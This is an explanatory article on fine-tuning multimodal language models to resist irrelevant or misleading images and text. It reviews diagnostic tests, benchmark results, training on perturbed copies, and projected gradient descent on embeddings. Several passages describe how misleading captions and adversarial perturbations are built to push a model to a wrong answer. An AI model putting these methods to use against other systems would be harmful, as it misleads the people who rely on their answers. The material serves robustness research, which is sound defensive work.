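# Fine-tuning multimodal language models with adversarial perturbations and a consistency loss to resist spurious inputs

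## What goes wrong when a multimodal model is given an irrelevant image or text?

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text. It can name the animal in a photograph or answer a text-only exam question. Its input often includes irrelevant material, such as a passage that a search tool fetched by mistake or a screenshot left over from earlier in a conversation. This material can change the model's answer even though it carries no information about the right one.

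*Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cai, Li and colleagues, University of California, Davis, 2026) calls this failure modality interference, meaning that the model's answer changes because of the modality, image or text, that the task does not need. To reduce it, the group fine-tunes the model on deliberately disturbed inputs. Some disturbances are chosen by hand, and others are computed with an optimisation procedure called projected gradient descent. The training also penalises the model when its answer to the disturbed input differs from its answer to the clean one. The severity of the interference varies greatly between models and depends heavily on the claims in the added material.

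### From pixels to an answer

Most current multimodal models join an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The image encoder, a network trained on pictures, turns the image into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch. The projector then maps each of those vectors into the space in which the language model represents text. The language model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a stored vector for each. The projected patch vectors and the token vectors are called embeddings. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the joined input as X = [V; H], where V holds the image embeddings and H the text embeddings.

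From here on, the same layers process both. The design doesn't mark which rows of X are relevant. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every position with a weighted average over that position and the ones before it. The weights add up to one, so an extra paragraph or picture takes some share of the weight whatever it contains, and so a model has to learn in training to ignore irrelevant material.

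After its last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Suppose the options A, B, C and D in a multiple-choice question receive logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, and A is correct. Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, A has a probability of 83%. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, here 0.19. If an irrelevant sentence raises B's logit from 2 to 4.5, A's probability drops to 37%, the loss rises to 1.00 and the model answers B. If the sentence raises B's logit only to 3.9, A's probability still drops to 51%, but the model answers A, so the effect can't be seen from the answers alone.

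Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and the training procedure moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process after the main training, on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Developers can hold some components fixed during fine-tuning; Cai and colleagues freeze the image encoder and train the projector and the language model.

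That choice has some independent support. Wang, Wang and Ding paired questions with photographs from other questions and trained a simple classifier on the projector's output. It identified the category of the irrelevant photograph 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Information about the photograph therefore reaches the language model, and the error arises there because the language model does not suppress it.

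### Accidents, deceptions and attacks

Some spurious inputs occur naturally in a scene. Fire hydrants usually appear on streets, for example, so a model can come to rely on the street to recognise the hydrant. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline that finds such cues automatically. GPT-4 proposes objects that tend to appear near a target object, a detector ranks a large set of images by how clearly each cue is present, and the model under test answers, in three phrasings, whether it sees the target. The pipeline then compares the model's accuracy on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images. GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, 88.0% of the time with the cue present and 67.6% without it. Llama-3.2 found fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes and in 83% of unusual settings such as warehouses, and it falsely reported hydrants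 seven times more often in street scenes than in random images.

These figures are skewed towards the worst case because the pipeline keeps the cue with the largest gap for each object. They also concern cues inside the image, which is the modality the task needs, so they fall outside modality interference as Cai and colleagues define it. The remedy may not address these cues either, because it does not change the image encoder, which Hosseini and colleagues found already shows the bias on its own.

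Misleading text, unlike merely irrelevant text, is written to produce a wrong answer. *MoGround* (2026) gives a language model the image, the question and the correct option, and instructs it to write a natural-sounding caption of the same scene that would lead a careful reader to one particular wrong option, changing only the detail that the question is about. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions they otherwise answer correctly, added text that contradicts the image, and found an average performance drop of 48.2%.

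An adversarial example in the strict sense does not need to mean anything. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, rather than the weights as in training, and changes the input in the direction that increases the loss. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to see. This literature also uses "adversarial" more loosely, and *MoGround* applies it to written captions. A misleading caption works through what it claims and anyone can write one, whereas computing a perturbation usually requires access to the model's internals.

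### The diagnostic test

Cai and colleagues test for interference by using tasks that need only one modality. Their image-heavy tasks can be answered from the picture and come from two sets of labelled photographs, Mini-ImageNet and Caltech-101. Their text-heavy tasks can be answered from the written question and come from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. They convert every task to multiple choice and perturb only the modality that it does not need.

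The text added before an image question is either a scientific fact unrelated to the picture or a misleading description that falsely ties one of the wrong options to the image. For example, a photograph of a fox might come with a sentence describing a teapot when "teapot" is one of the options. The image added to a text question is random pixels, an entirely black or white canvas, or an unrelated real photograph.

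They describe the test as a causal experiment. In their graph, one path runs from the image to its internal representation and on to the answer, and a parallel path runs from the text to its representation and on to the same answer. When the task is to classify a photograph, only the image path should determine the answer. The experimenter keeps the image fixed and adds text alongside the question and its options, so any change in the answer must have come through the text path. This is an intervention in Judea Pearl's sense, because the experimenter sets a variable rather than observing its value, and they cite his work on causal inference.

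To measure the effect, each example is scored 1 if the model's preferred answer differs before and after the change, and 0 if it stays the same. The average over a test set is the share of answers that changed. This share includes switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy. It doesn't reflect shifts like the one above, in which A falls from 83% to 51% but remains the preferred answer.

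Cai and colleagues say they will report this change rate, but every results table in the paper gives accuracy instead. Accuracy still limits what the rate can be, and the limits are tight in the most striking cases. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, answers 95.3% of the Mini-ImageNet questions correctly when nothing is added and 43.5% when a misleading description comes first, so its answers for at least 1,036 of the 2,000 test images (51.8%) went from right to wrong. Only 4.7% of the answers were wrong to begin with, so at most that many could have gone from wrong to right. At least 38.8% of the questions were therefore answered correctly both times, which means that at most 61.2% of the answers changed.

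When the loss in accuracy is small, the same arithmetic reveals almost nothing about how many answers changed. On MMLU, the same model's accuracy falls from 46.3% to 45.2% when a real photograph replaces random pixels, which could mean that 1.1% of its answers changed or that most of them did. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted changed answers in *When Irrelevant Text Matters* and showed that a small change in accuracy can hide many more changed answers. They took yes-or-no questions about images and added a random Wikipedia passage, filtered to be unrelated to the picture. On MME, a broad test of perception and simple reasoning, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose by only 0.1 point even though 9.0% of its answers flipped, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

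### Fifteen models before any defence

Cai and colleagues ran the test on 15 open models in the form their developers released. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on one image task and one text task.

| Model | Mini-ImageNet, nothing added | Unrelated fact | Misleading description | OpenBookQA, random pixels | Real photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92.0 | 87.1 | 13.6 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
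| InstructBLIP-13B | 93.0 | 81.6 | 50.9 | 44.7 | 39.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3 | 93.4 | 43.5 | 62.4 | 56.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 95.6 | 94.1 | 73.0 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 93.4 | 90.0 | 28.5 | 54.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 87.7 | 85.7 |
| LLaVA-Next-72B | 97.7 | 97.8 | 83.0 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| LLaVA-Next-110B | 98.4 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| InternVL2-2B | 91.9 | 88.6 | 25.5 | 46.3 | 36.2 |
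| Qwen2-VL-2B | 98.7 | 98.6 | 75.8 | 59.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.0 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 98.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 79.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 86.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99.6 | 99.1 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.3 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 87.0 | 85.7 |

Misleading descriptions cause by far the largest losses, but the size of the loss varies widely between models. InstructBLIP-7B, from 2023, falls from 92.0% to 13.6%, while Qwen3-VL-8B, from 2025, falls from 99.3% to 97.2%. The median loss is 14.7 points, but hardly any models are close to it. Six lose about five points or fewer, and four lose more than fifty. Losses on the text benchmarks are much smaller. When a real photograph replaces random pixels, the median loss is 2.1 points on OpenBookQA and 1.1 on MMLU, and the largest is 10.1 points, for InternVL2-2B on OpenBookQA.

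The table does not show that irrelevant text harms these models more than irrelevant images do, because the two disturbances are not alike. A misleading description supports a particular wrong answer, and no image in the test does anything similar. An unrelated photograph is better compared with an unrelated fact. Unrelated facts lower scores on Mini-ImageNet by a median of 0.5 points, which is less than the drop an unrelated photograph causes on OpenBookQA. This comparison is also imperfect, because the image tasks are so easy for these models that a small disturbance seldom changes an answer. *Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) provides better evidence for a real asymmetry by switching tasks in the middle of a conversation. In both open and proprietary models, a history of text-only tasks badly hurt later image tasks, while a history of image tasks did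 little harm to later text tasks.

A misleading description may also not be irrelevant, since it makes a claim about the picture. People often supply true descriptions with their pictures, so weighing a description is useful in other cases. Wang, Yao and colleagues showed models the same unrelated passages with and without the introductory line "The following caption is possibly related to the image:". Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers on MME without the line and 42.0% with it, and nearly all the changes with the line went from yes to no. A large part of what looks like distraction may therefore be the model acting on a hint about what the text is for, and the sentences that Cai and colleagues tie to the image give a stronger hint than that line does.

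Two of the baselines used to measure the defence's gains are uncertain because they differ between the paper's tables. In the tables that compare versions of the method, the row for InstructBLIP-13B before training is identical to the row for LLaVA-1.5-13B. It gives InstructBLIP-13B a score of 73.0% under misleading text, but the comparison of 15 models gives it 50.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a real photograph scores 80.9% on OpenBookQA in one table and 77.5% in another, although Cai and colleagues report less than 0.2 points of variation between runs.

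### The missing text-only baseline

For text questions, the paper's "original" condition already includes the random-pixel image. No run leaves the image out, so the table shows how much worse the model does with a photograph than with noise, but not how much adding any image at all hurts performance.

Random pixels appear to lower accuracy themselves. On OpenBookQA, LLaVA-1.5-13B scores 65.9% with random pixels and 69.1% with a white canvas, while Qwen2-VL-2B scores 59.6% and 63.8%. An irrelevant photograph lowers LLaVA-1.5-13B's score by 5.3 points relative to the white canvas, but by only 2.1 points relative to random pixels, the baseline the paper uses.

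Wang, Wang and Ding made the missing comparison between an unrelated photograph and no image, though on different questions. They tested 13 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. Compared with no image, an unrelated photograph lowered accuracy by a median of 5.0 points, and random noise in place of the image embeddings lowered it by 2.1. MMBench questions normally need their picture, so the models were mostly guessing with either replacement. Their median accuracy was 85.4% with the right image and 36.1% with the wrong one. An unrelated photograph can easily pull a guess toward a particular wrong answer. Models should be less affected when the written question contains everything needed to answer it, but how much less is unknown.

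In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on synthetic logic puzzles, with 1,000 puzzles per condition. The models have 5.6 to 8 billion weights and accept text, images and sound. In each puzzle, one fact decides the answer and the other facts are distractors. For example, "Erin is friendly" is the deciding fact when a rule says that friendly people are clean. The models averaged 94.5% accuracy when every fact was in text, but 70.3% when the deciding fact was in one modality and the distractors were in the others.

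The drop of 24 points overstates the effect of distraction, because the deciding fact may now be in the picture or the audio, and these models handle both less well than text. They scored 65.3% with everything in images and 74.7% with everything in audio. If the deciding fact appears equally often in text, images and audio, this weakness alone would bring the score down to about 78%. The remaining drop of about eight points is a rough estimate of the effect of distractors arriving through other channels.

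### How an irrelevant passage tips an answer

For yes-or-no questions Wang, Yao and colleagues went below the level of answers and looked at the margin, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A positive margin means the model answers yes. They plotted the margin with the irrelevant passage against the margin without it and found that the points lie close to a straight line:

margin with passage ≈ a × (margin without passage) + b

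For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a test of whether a named object is in the picture, a is 0.55 and b is −1.05, and the line accounts for 90% of the variance. The passage shrinks the model's original preference by almost half and then pushes it towards "no". The new tipping point is an old margin of 1.91 (1.05 / 0.55), which corresponds to a probability of about 87% for "yes". So a "yes" that the model gave with 80% probability will tend to flip, and one that it gave with 95% will tend to survive. Consistent with this, flips cluster among the questions on which the model was least decided.

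The proposed explanation is based on attention. The passage takes a share of the attention weight, so the contribution of the image and the question is scaled by a factor below one (the slope a), and the passage adds a contribution of its own (the offset b). This first-order approximation assumes that adding the passage barely changes the attention scores of the original tokens. It fits the effect of the introductory line, which reduced the slope and left the offset about the same.

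It also helps explain why the easy image tasks hold up well against unrelated facts. A model that recognises a photograph with near certainty can lose some confidence without changing its answer. A misleading description is more likely to change the answer, because it pushes the model towards one particular alternative.

### Do larger models resist better?

In the LLaVA-Next family, robustness to misleading text jumps between the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter models but doesn't rise steadily after that, although Cai and colleagues say it "steadily improves" with size. On Mini-ImageNet, their figures are 28.5% at 7 billion parameters, 90.2% at 34 billion, 83.0% at 72 billion and 93.3% at 110 billion. On Caltech-101, they are 31.6%, 93.6%, 91.2% and 93.1%, so the 34-billion model scores highest.

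The versions of LLaVA-Next may also differ in more than size. The paper does not state which language model each one contains, and the release it cites is subtitled "Stronger LLMs with better visual instruction tuning", which suggests that the language model changed along with the scale. If so, the improvement from 7 to 34 billion parameters may come as much from a better language model as from a larger one.

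The claim holds up better in pairs from a single generation, which make a cleaner comparison. In all five such pairs (InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL), the larger model scores higher under misleading text, sometimes by a wide margin, as with LLaVA-1.5 (73.0% against 43.5%). But model family matters at least as much as size. Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters reaches 94.9%, above LLaVA-Next with 110 billion. The advantage of size is also specific to misleading text. Unrelated facts lower the score of InstructBLIP-13B by 11.4 points and that of the smaller InstructBLIP by 4.9, and an unrelated photograph lowers the scores of both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL by 5.3 points on OpenBookQA.

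In other studies, the effect of model size reverses depending on the conditions. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B changed fewer answers than Qwen2-VL-2B on all four benchmarks when the irrelevant passage came without comment, but more on all four when a line called the passage possibly related. Wang, Wang and Ding report that an irrelevant photograph lowered scores by a median of 5.4 points for models with at least 3 billion weights and 2.9 points for smaller ones. They suggest that small models make less use of pictures in general, though they tested only three small models, so the evidence for a difference is weak. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which the influence of misleading text depended on model scale, the text's relevance and the order of the tokens. Larger models seem to be better at ignoring irrelevant text that comes without comment,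 but they may be more influenced by it when it is described as possibly related.

### More recent commercial models

All 15 models in the table are open, and the newest are from 2025. Tests on commercial systems are similar, but the material they add is related to the task rather than irrelevant.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested models on about 500 images of unusual scenes and added text that correctly described each scene. The text raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 8.6% to 29.3%, but lowered GPT-5.1's from 26.3% to 17.8% and Gemini 2.5's from 56.3% to 44.1%. Since even accurate text can lower a model's accuracy, we shouldn't assume that irrelevant text is harmless.

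*ImgMT* (2026) tested four models on translating text taken from pictures, with and without the picture attached. For GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best and worst conditions differed by at most half a point on a 100-point scale of translation quality, which may be only variation between runs. None of the four models, including Qwen3.5, did best with the full picture. This is consistent with the small losses on text tasks in the older open models, though a picture that contains the text to be translated is a mild test of distraction.

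## How is a training batch built from clean and hand-perturbed examples?

Cai and colleagues train models on the same kinds of perturbation used in their diagnostic test. Each image-heavy or text-heavy question appears in a batch twice, once clean and once with irrelevant material added, and the correct answer is the same both times. Ordinary questions about images fill the rest of the batch.

### Three pools of questions

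The image-heavy pool, D_img, holds 4,935 labelled photographs from Mini-ImageNet and 8,124 from Caltech-101. The text-heavy pool, D_text, holds 4,957 questions from OpenBookQA and an unclear number from MMLU. The paper's data table lists "7M" for MMLU, which is probably a mistake, since the benchmark has only about 16,000 questions.

The third pool, D_VQA, holds ordinary visual questions, which may need both the image and the text. They come from the data used for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests. For the LLaVA models, the pool is LLaVA-Instruct, with 624,610 examples. InstructBLIP also gets 109,765 examples from TextCaps, a set of captions for images that contain writing. Qwen2.5-VL's developers have not released their instruction data, so LLaVA-Instruct stands in for it.

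The image-heavy and text-heavy examples are multiple choice, as in the diagnostic test, so a labelled photograph needs a question and some wrong labels as options. An exam question needs an image, which in the clean version is presumably random pixels, as in the test, though the paper doesn't specify this.

Each example is then a triple (x_I, x_T, a), for the image, the text and the answer. The perturbed copy of an image-heavy example is (x_I, x̃_T, a), where x̃_T is the text with irrelevant material added. The perturbed copy of a text-heavy example is (x̃_I, x_T, a), where x̃_I is a substitute image. The full training set is the union of five parts:

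D_AUG = D_img ∪ D_img,pert ∪ D_text ∪ D_text,pert ∪ D_VQA

The ordinary visual questions have no perturbed copies. Their answers may depend on the image, the text or both, so replacing the image or adding a false description could make the label wrong.

### A dog and a copper wire

Suppose a clean example has a photograph of a dog, the question "What does the picture show?", the options cat, dog, teapot and bicycle, and the answer "dog". To make the perturbed copy, the program adds a sentence such as "This picture shows a teapot on a table" before the question. Everything else, including the answer, stays the same.

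A written question might ask whether a wooden spoon, a copper wire, a rubber glove or a glass cup carries electricity best. The clean example pairs this question with an uninformative image, while the perturbed copy pairs it with a real photograph, such as one of a beach. The question's wording and the answer, the copper wire, are the same in both.

In both cases the label stays correct because the program never alters the modality that determines it. This requires knowing in advance which modality determines the label, and here that follows from the choice of dataset.

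The program makes the perturbed copies as it assembles each batch, so the same photograph can be paired with a different sentence when it appears again. Cai and colleagues do not report how often the program picks a misleading description rather than an unrelated fact, or a photograph rather than a blank canvas.

### The supervised loss

A batch B has the same five parts as the training set:

B = B_img ∪ B_img,pert ∪ B_text ∪ B_text,pert ∪ B_VQA

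The supervised loss is the average of the cross-entropy loss over everything in the batch:

L_sft = (1/|B|) × Σ L_cls(x_I, x_T, a)

Here |B| is the number of examples in the batch, and L_cls is the loss on the tokens of the correct answer. The model predicts each of these tokens from the input and the answer tokens before it. The formula applies equally to clean and perturbed examples.

Even so, the perturbed copies can dominate the early updates. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 95% on the clean example, but with the false caption it gives "dog" 20% and "teapot" 75%. The cross-entropy losses are 0.05 and 1.61. The size of the gradient on the correct option's logit is one minus that option's probability, so the gradient raising the "dog" logit is 0.05 for the clean example and 0.80 for the perturbed copy, sixteen times as large. The copy also lowers the "teapot" logit, with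 a gradient of size 0.75. As the model learns to ignore the caption, these gradients shrink and the two examples contribute about equally to the update.

The balance between the pools also depends on whether L_cls sums or averages the losses of an answer's tokens, which the formula doesn't specify. The answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, while many LLaVA-Instruct answers run to several sentences. One long answer can therefore outweigh many single-letter answers if the losses are summed, whereas averaging them within each answer gives every example the same weight.

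### Eight examples or twelve?

The published settings for LLaVA-1.5-7B are a batch size of 8 per GPU, a share of 0.25 each for image-heavy and text-heavy examples, and one epoch of training, which normally means one pass through the data. Under these settings, a batch could be built in two ways, depending on whether the perturbed copies count towards the 8.

| Part of the batch | Copies added to the 8 | Copies counted in the 8 |
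|---|---|---|
| Clean image-heavy | 2 | 1 |
| Perturbed image-heavy | 2 | 1 |
| Clean text-heavy | 2 | 1 |
| Perturbed text-heavy | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary visual questions | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

The described procedure suggests a batch of twelve examples, because the program generates the perturbed copies after it has drawn the image-heavy and text-heavy examples and filled the remaining places with visual questions. But the notation suggests eight, since the settings give |B| as 8 and B includes the copies in the batch formula. Ordinary visual questions make up a third of a batch of twelve and half of a batch of eight. Anyone trying to reproduce the results would have to choose one size or check the code.

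"One epoch" is also unclear, because the pools differ so much in size that the choice of pool greatly changes how much the model trains on naming objects. At four visual questions per batch, one pass through LLaVA-Instruct takes about 156,000 single-GPU batches. In that pass, the model would train on each of the 13,059 photographs in the image-heavy pool about 24 times if a batch holds two clean photographs, or 12 times if it holds one. If training instead stopped after one pass through those photographs, it would cover only 4% to 8% of LLaVA-Instruct.

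### What is trained and what is frozen

Training updates the projector and the language model in every model and leaves the image encoder frozen. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it updates all of the language model's weights, at a learning rate of 0.00002, rather than only a small add-on.

InstructBLIP has an extra component, the Q-Former, which sits between the image encoder and the projection layer and condenses the encoder's output into a short list of vectors. Cai and colleagues also freeze the Q-Former. They argue that it learned from matching images and texts, and the perturbed examples deliberately break that match. When they trained it on these examples, they saw unstable representations and overfitting to spurious links between the modalities. With the Q-Former frozen, the visual features keep their quality and the language model has to learn to filter out the misleading material. The argument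 is plausible, but they give no scores for training with the Q-Former unfrozen, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Why a false caption should lose its influence

Training makes a model rely on a cue only to the extent that the cue helps predict the answer. In most image data, the text that comes with a picture describes it, so relying on the text lowers the loss. The perturbed copies break this link by adding unrelated facts. Such a fact appears equally often with photographs of dogs and of teapots, so it carries no information about the label, and any weight the model gives it only adds error. Only the photograph reliably predicts the label in both the clean and perturbed versions.

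This argument is weaker for misleading descriptions, because they always name a wrong option and so help the model rule it out. With four options, a model that could not see the picture would improve from 25% to 33% accuracy by avoiding the option named in the description. Training could therefore teach the model to reject the named option rather than to ignore the description.

The results show faint signs of this. After training on the augmented data without the method's other parts, LLaVA-1.5-13B scores 98.1% on clean Mini-ImageNet questions, 96.8% with an unrelated fact and 98.4% with a misleading description. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 98.5% on clean Caltech-101 questions and 99.0% with a misleading description. The Caltech-101 difference is about five of the 1,020 test images, so it may well be chance. A test with true captions would help settle the matter, because a model that had learned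 distrust would do worse with them, but the paper doesn't include one.

### What the perturbed copies achieve by themselves

Cai and colleagues compare training on the augmented set with training on only ordinary visual questions. The table shows accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with a misleading description added.

| Model | Before training | Visual questions only | Augmented set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94.9 | 95.3 | 98.6 |
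| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.3 | 96.0 | 99.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.5 | 41.5 | 98.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73.0 | 72.0 | 98.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 13.6 | 16.3 | 38.2 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 50.9 | 8.0 | 9.3 |

For InstructBLIP-13B the first figure comes from the comparison of 15 models, to avoid the duplicated baseline in the ablation table.

Training on the augmented set almost eliminates the problem in the LLaVA models, while more training on visual questions does not reduce it. The 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, even after training on false captions, still answers wrongly more than 90% of the time when given one, either by following the caption or by picking another wrong option. It scores 98.2% when given an unrelated fact. False captions may have made up too small a share of the copies for this model. The frozen Q-Former can't be the main obstacle, because the same model with the same parts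 frozen reaches 98% when the consistency loss is added.

On text tasks, much of the improvement comes from training on questions from the same datasets used for testing, although the questions themselves are different. This makes the model better at OpenBookQA whether or not it becomes more resistant to spurious inputs. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rises by 20.8 points with an unrelated photograph, from 56.4% to 77.2%, and by 16.2 points with random pixels, from 62.4% to 78.6%. The gap between the two conditions shrinks by only 4.6 points.

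The ablation includes no version trained on the clean image-heavy and text-heavy questions without their perturbed copies, so it can't separate the effect of the copies from the effect of the new tasks.

The extra questions do not seem to harm ordinary visual question answering. All six models average 0.4 to 6.5 points higher on three visual benchmarks when trained on the augmented set than when trained on visual questions alone. Those benchmarks are multiple choice, like the added questions, so familiarity with the format may explain some of the gain.

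### Earlier forms of augmentation

Other groups had already retrained multimodal models on perturbed inputs, but they perturbed the part of the input that matters. In *Surprisingly Fragile*, Stewart, Horawalavithana and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write ten paraphrases of each question about an image, a video or a spoken passage. They kept three for training, chosen at random or by their similarity to the text or the other modality. They then retrained only the decoder, which generates the answer, in two models, OFASys and Unified-IO.

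Paraphrasing image questions cut Unified-IO's score from 0.69 to 0.35 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. Stewart and colleagues then retrained models on three paraphrases of each question in place of the original, which improved accuracy on paraphrased questions regardless of how the three were chosen. Repeating each original question three times gave substantially worse results, so the gain came from the variety and not just from more training steps. On the original image questions, the models retrained on paraphrases did slightly worse than models trained on the originals. Cai and colleagues keep the clean version in the batch, which should guard against that loss.

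In *Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting*, Tsai, Yen and colleagues (2025) turn every input into text, for example by captioning images, and then train a predictor on the text. To perturb an example, they give a language model the text and its correct label and tell it to add noise, drop information or change the order so that the meaning shifts towards the opposite label. The predictor still has to produce the original label.

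Adversarial rewording improves accuracy only slightly over random rewording. On PetFinder, where the task is to predict how quickly someone will adopt a pet, accuracy with some modalities missing was 36.2% without perturbation, 37.0% with random rewording and 37.8% with adversarial rewording. The approach also carries a risk that Cai and colleagues avoid. If the language model removes or reverses the information that determines the answer, the predictor trains on text that no longer matches its label.

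### Disturbances that nobody thought of

A perturbed copy gives the model practice with the kind of material added to it. Unrelated facts and false captions give no direct practice with garbled scanned text or an instruction hidden in a screenshot. The ordinary visual questions have no perturbed copies, so the model also gets no practice with irrelevant material around a question that needs both modalities, such as a stray search result beside a question about a chart.

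Cai and colleagues acknowledge that no list of hand-made perturbations can be complete, so they also use projected gradient descent, which doesn't require anyone to think of a caption or picture.

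## How does projected gradient descent perturb the embeddings?

To apply projected gradient descent (PGD), Cai and colleagues add a little random noise to the embeddings of the irrelevant modality, adjust the noise in the direction that raises the loss on the correct answer, and clip it so that no coordinate changes by more than a fixed amount. The model then trains on the altered embeddings, with the correct answer unchanged.

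The basic procedure comes from work on image classifiers, and other groups had already applied it to the embeddings of language models and of models that combine images with text. Cai and colleagues add a mask that protects the modality the task needs. They also use the raw gradient to set the size of each step, so we can't tell from the published settings how far the perturbation ends up from its initial random noise.

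### A search inside the training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ are the network's weights, L is the loss and E is the average over the training data. The perturbation δ must come from S, the set of allowed perturbations. For images, they allowed each pixel to change by at most ε, so S is a box around zero.

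The inner problem is to find the perturbation in the box that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss at that perturbation. If the worst loss in the box is small enough, no perturbation in the box can make the network answer wrongly. Training on hand-made examples does not guarantee this, even for small changes to those examples.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks. PGD finds an approximate answer. It starts at a random point in the box and repeats one update:

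δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(g), −ε, ε)

The gradient g with respect to the input has one number for each pixel. Taking the sign reduces each number to +1 or −1, so every pixel value changes by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. Clipping, the "projection" in the name, moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. The procedure increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

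To check whether PGD gets stuck at low local maxima of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different perturbations but reached very similar losses. They conjectured that other methods relying only on gradients wouldn't find much higher losses, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand those methods too.

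They support the outer update partly with experiments. A classical theorem justifies updating the weights with the gradient at the worst point, but these networks don't quite meet its conditions, and PGD finds that point only approximately. In their experiments, the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. A wide network trained in the usual way scored 95.2% on clean images, so the protection seems to have lowered accuracy on them by about eight points.

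They also found that training against single-step perturbations gave no protection from PGD when the bound was large, because the network overfitted to a narrow set of perturbations. With a small bound, the loss is often nearly linear within it, so one step finds nearly the same perturbation as many. This matters because Cai and colleagues use a small bound and only one or two steps.

### From pixels to word embeddings

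Words are discrete, so they can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *FreeLB* by perturbing the word embeddings. They wanted the perturbations only for their effect on training, so the perturbed embeddings didn't have to correspond to sentences a person could read.

Their update differs from the one for images in how it measures size:

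δ ← project(δ + α × g / ‖g‖), keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The bound ε now limits the perturbation of the whole sentence rather than each coordinate, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its norm exceeds ε. Dividing the gradient by its norm gives every step the same length, α, however steep the loss is.

FreeLB also trains on the perturbation from every step, whereas ordinary PGD training uses only the last one. Zhu and colleagues compute the gradient for the weights at each step, which adds almost no computation, and average these gradients into one update. With three steps, the effect resembles training on a batch three times as large.

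Adversarial training raised accuracy slightly here, although it had lowered the accuracy of image classifiers on clean inputs. BERT-base, a small language model, went from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The larger RoBERTa went from 88.5 to 88.8 on GLUE, and from 64.4% to 65.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. On most GLUE tasks, the best settings were two or three steps and a bound between 0.15 and 0.6.

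Zhu and colleagues call their perturbations strictly stronger than changes to the text, because they can reach embeddings that no word has. That is doubtful when the bound is tight, because replacing one word with another can move an embedding further than the bound allows. Perturbing existing embeddings also cannot insert a new sentence.

Both limits also apply to the defence. PGD explores only a small neighbourhood of the inputs already in the batch, so it doesn't directly prepare the model for a new caption or picture. Cai and colleagues accept that the defence is a partial solution for this reason. Training on tiny changes to embeddings may still help a model ignore unfamiliar sentences and pictures, but only tests on such inputs can establish that.

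### Perturbing images and text in turn

The closest forerunner of the defence is VILLA, a method from *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The paper applies VILLA mainly to UNITER, a model that answers questions about images. UNITER gets its image features from an object detector, which produces one vector for each region of the image. In each pass through the model, VILLA perturbs either these vectors or the word embeddings, but never both.

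The training loss has three parts: the ordinary loss on the clean example, the loss with the image perturbed plus the loss with the text perturbed, and a penalty that grows as the outputs for perturbed and clean inputs diverge. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Gan and colleagues took the normalised step and the averaging of gradients from FreeLB and typically used three steps.

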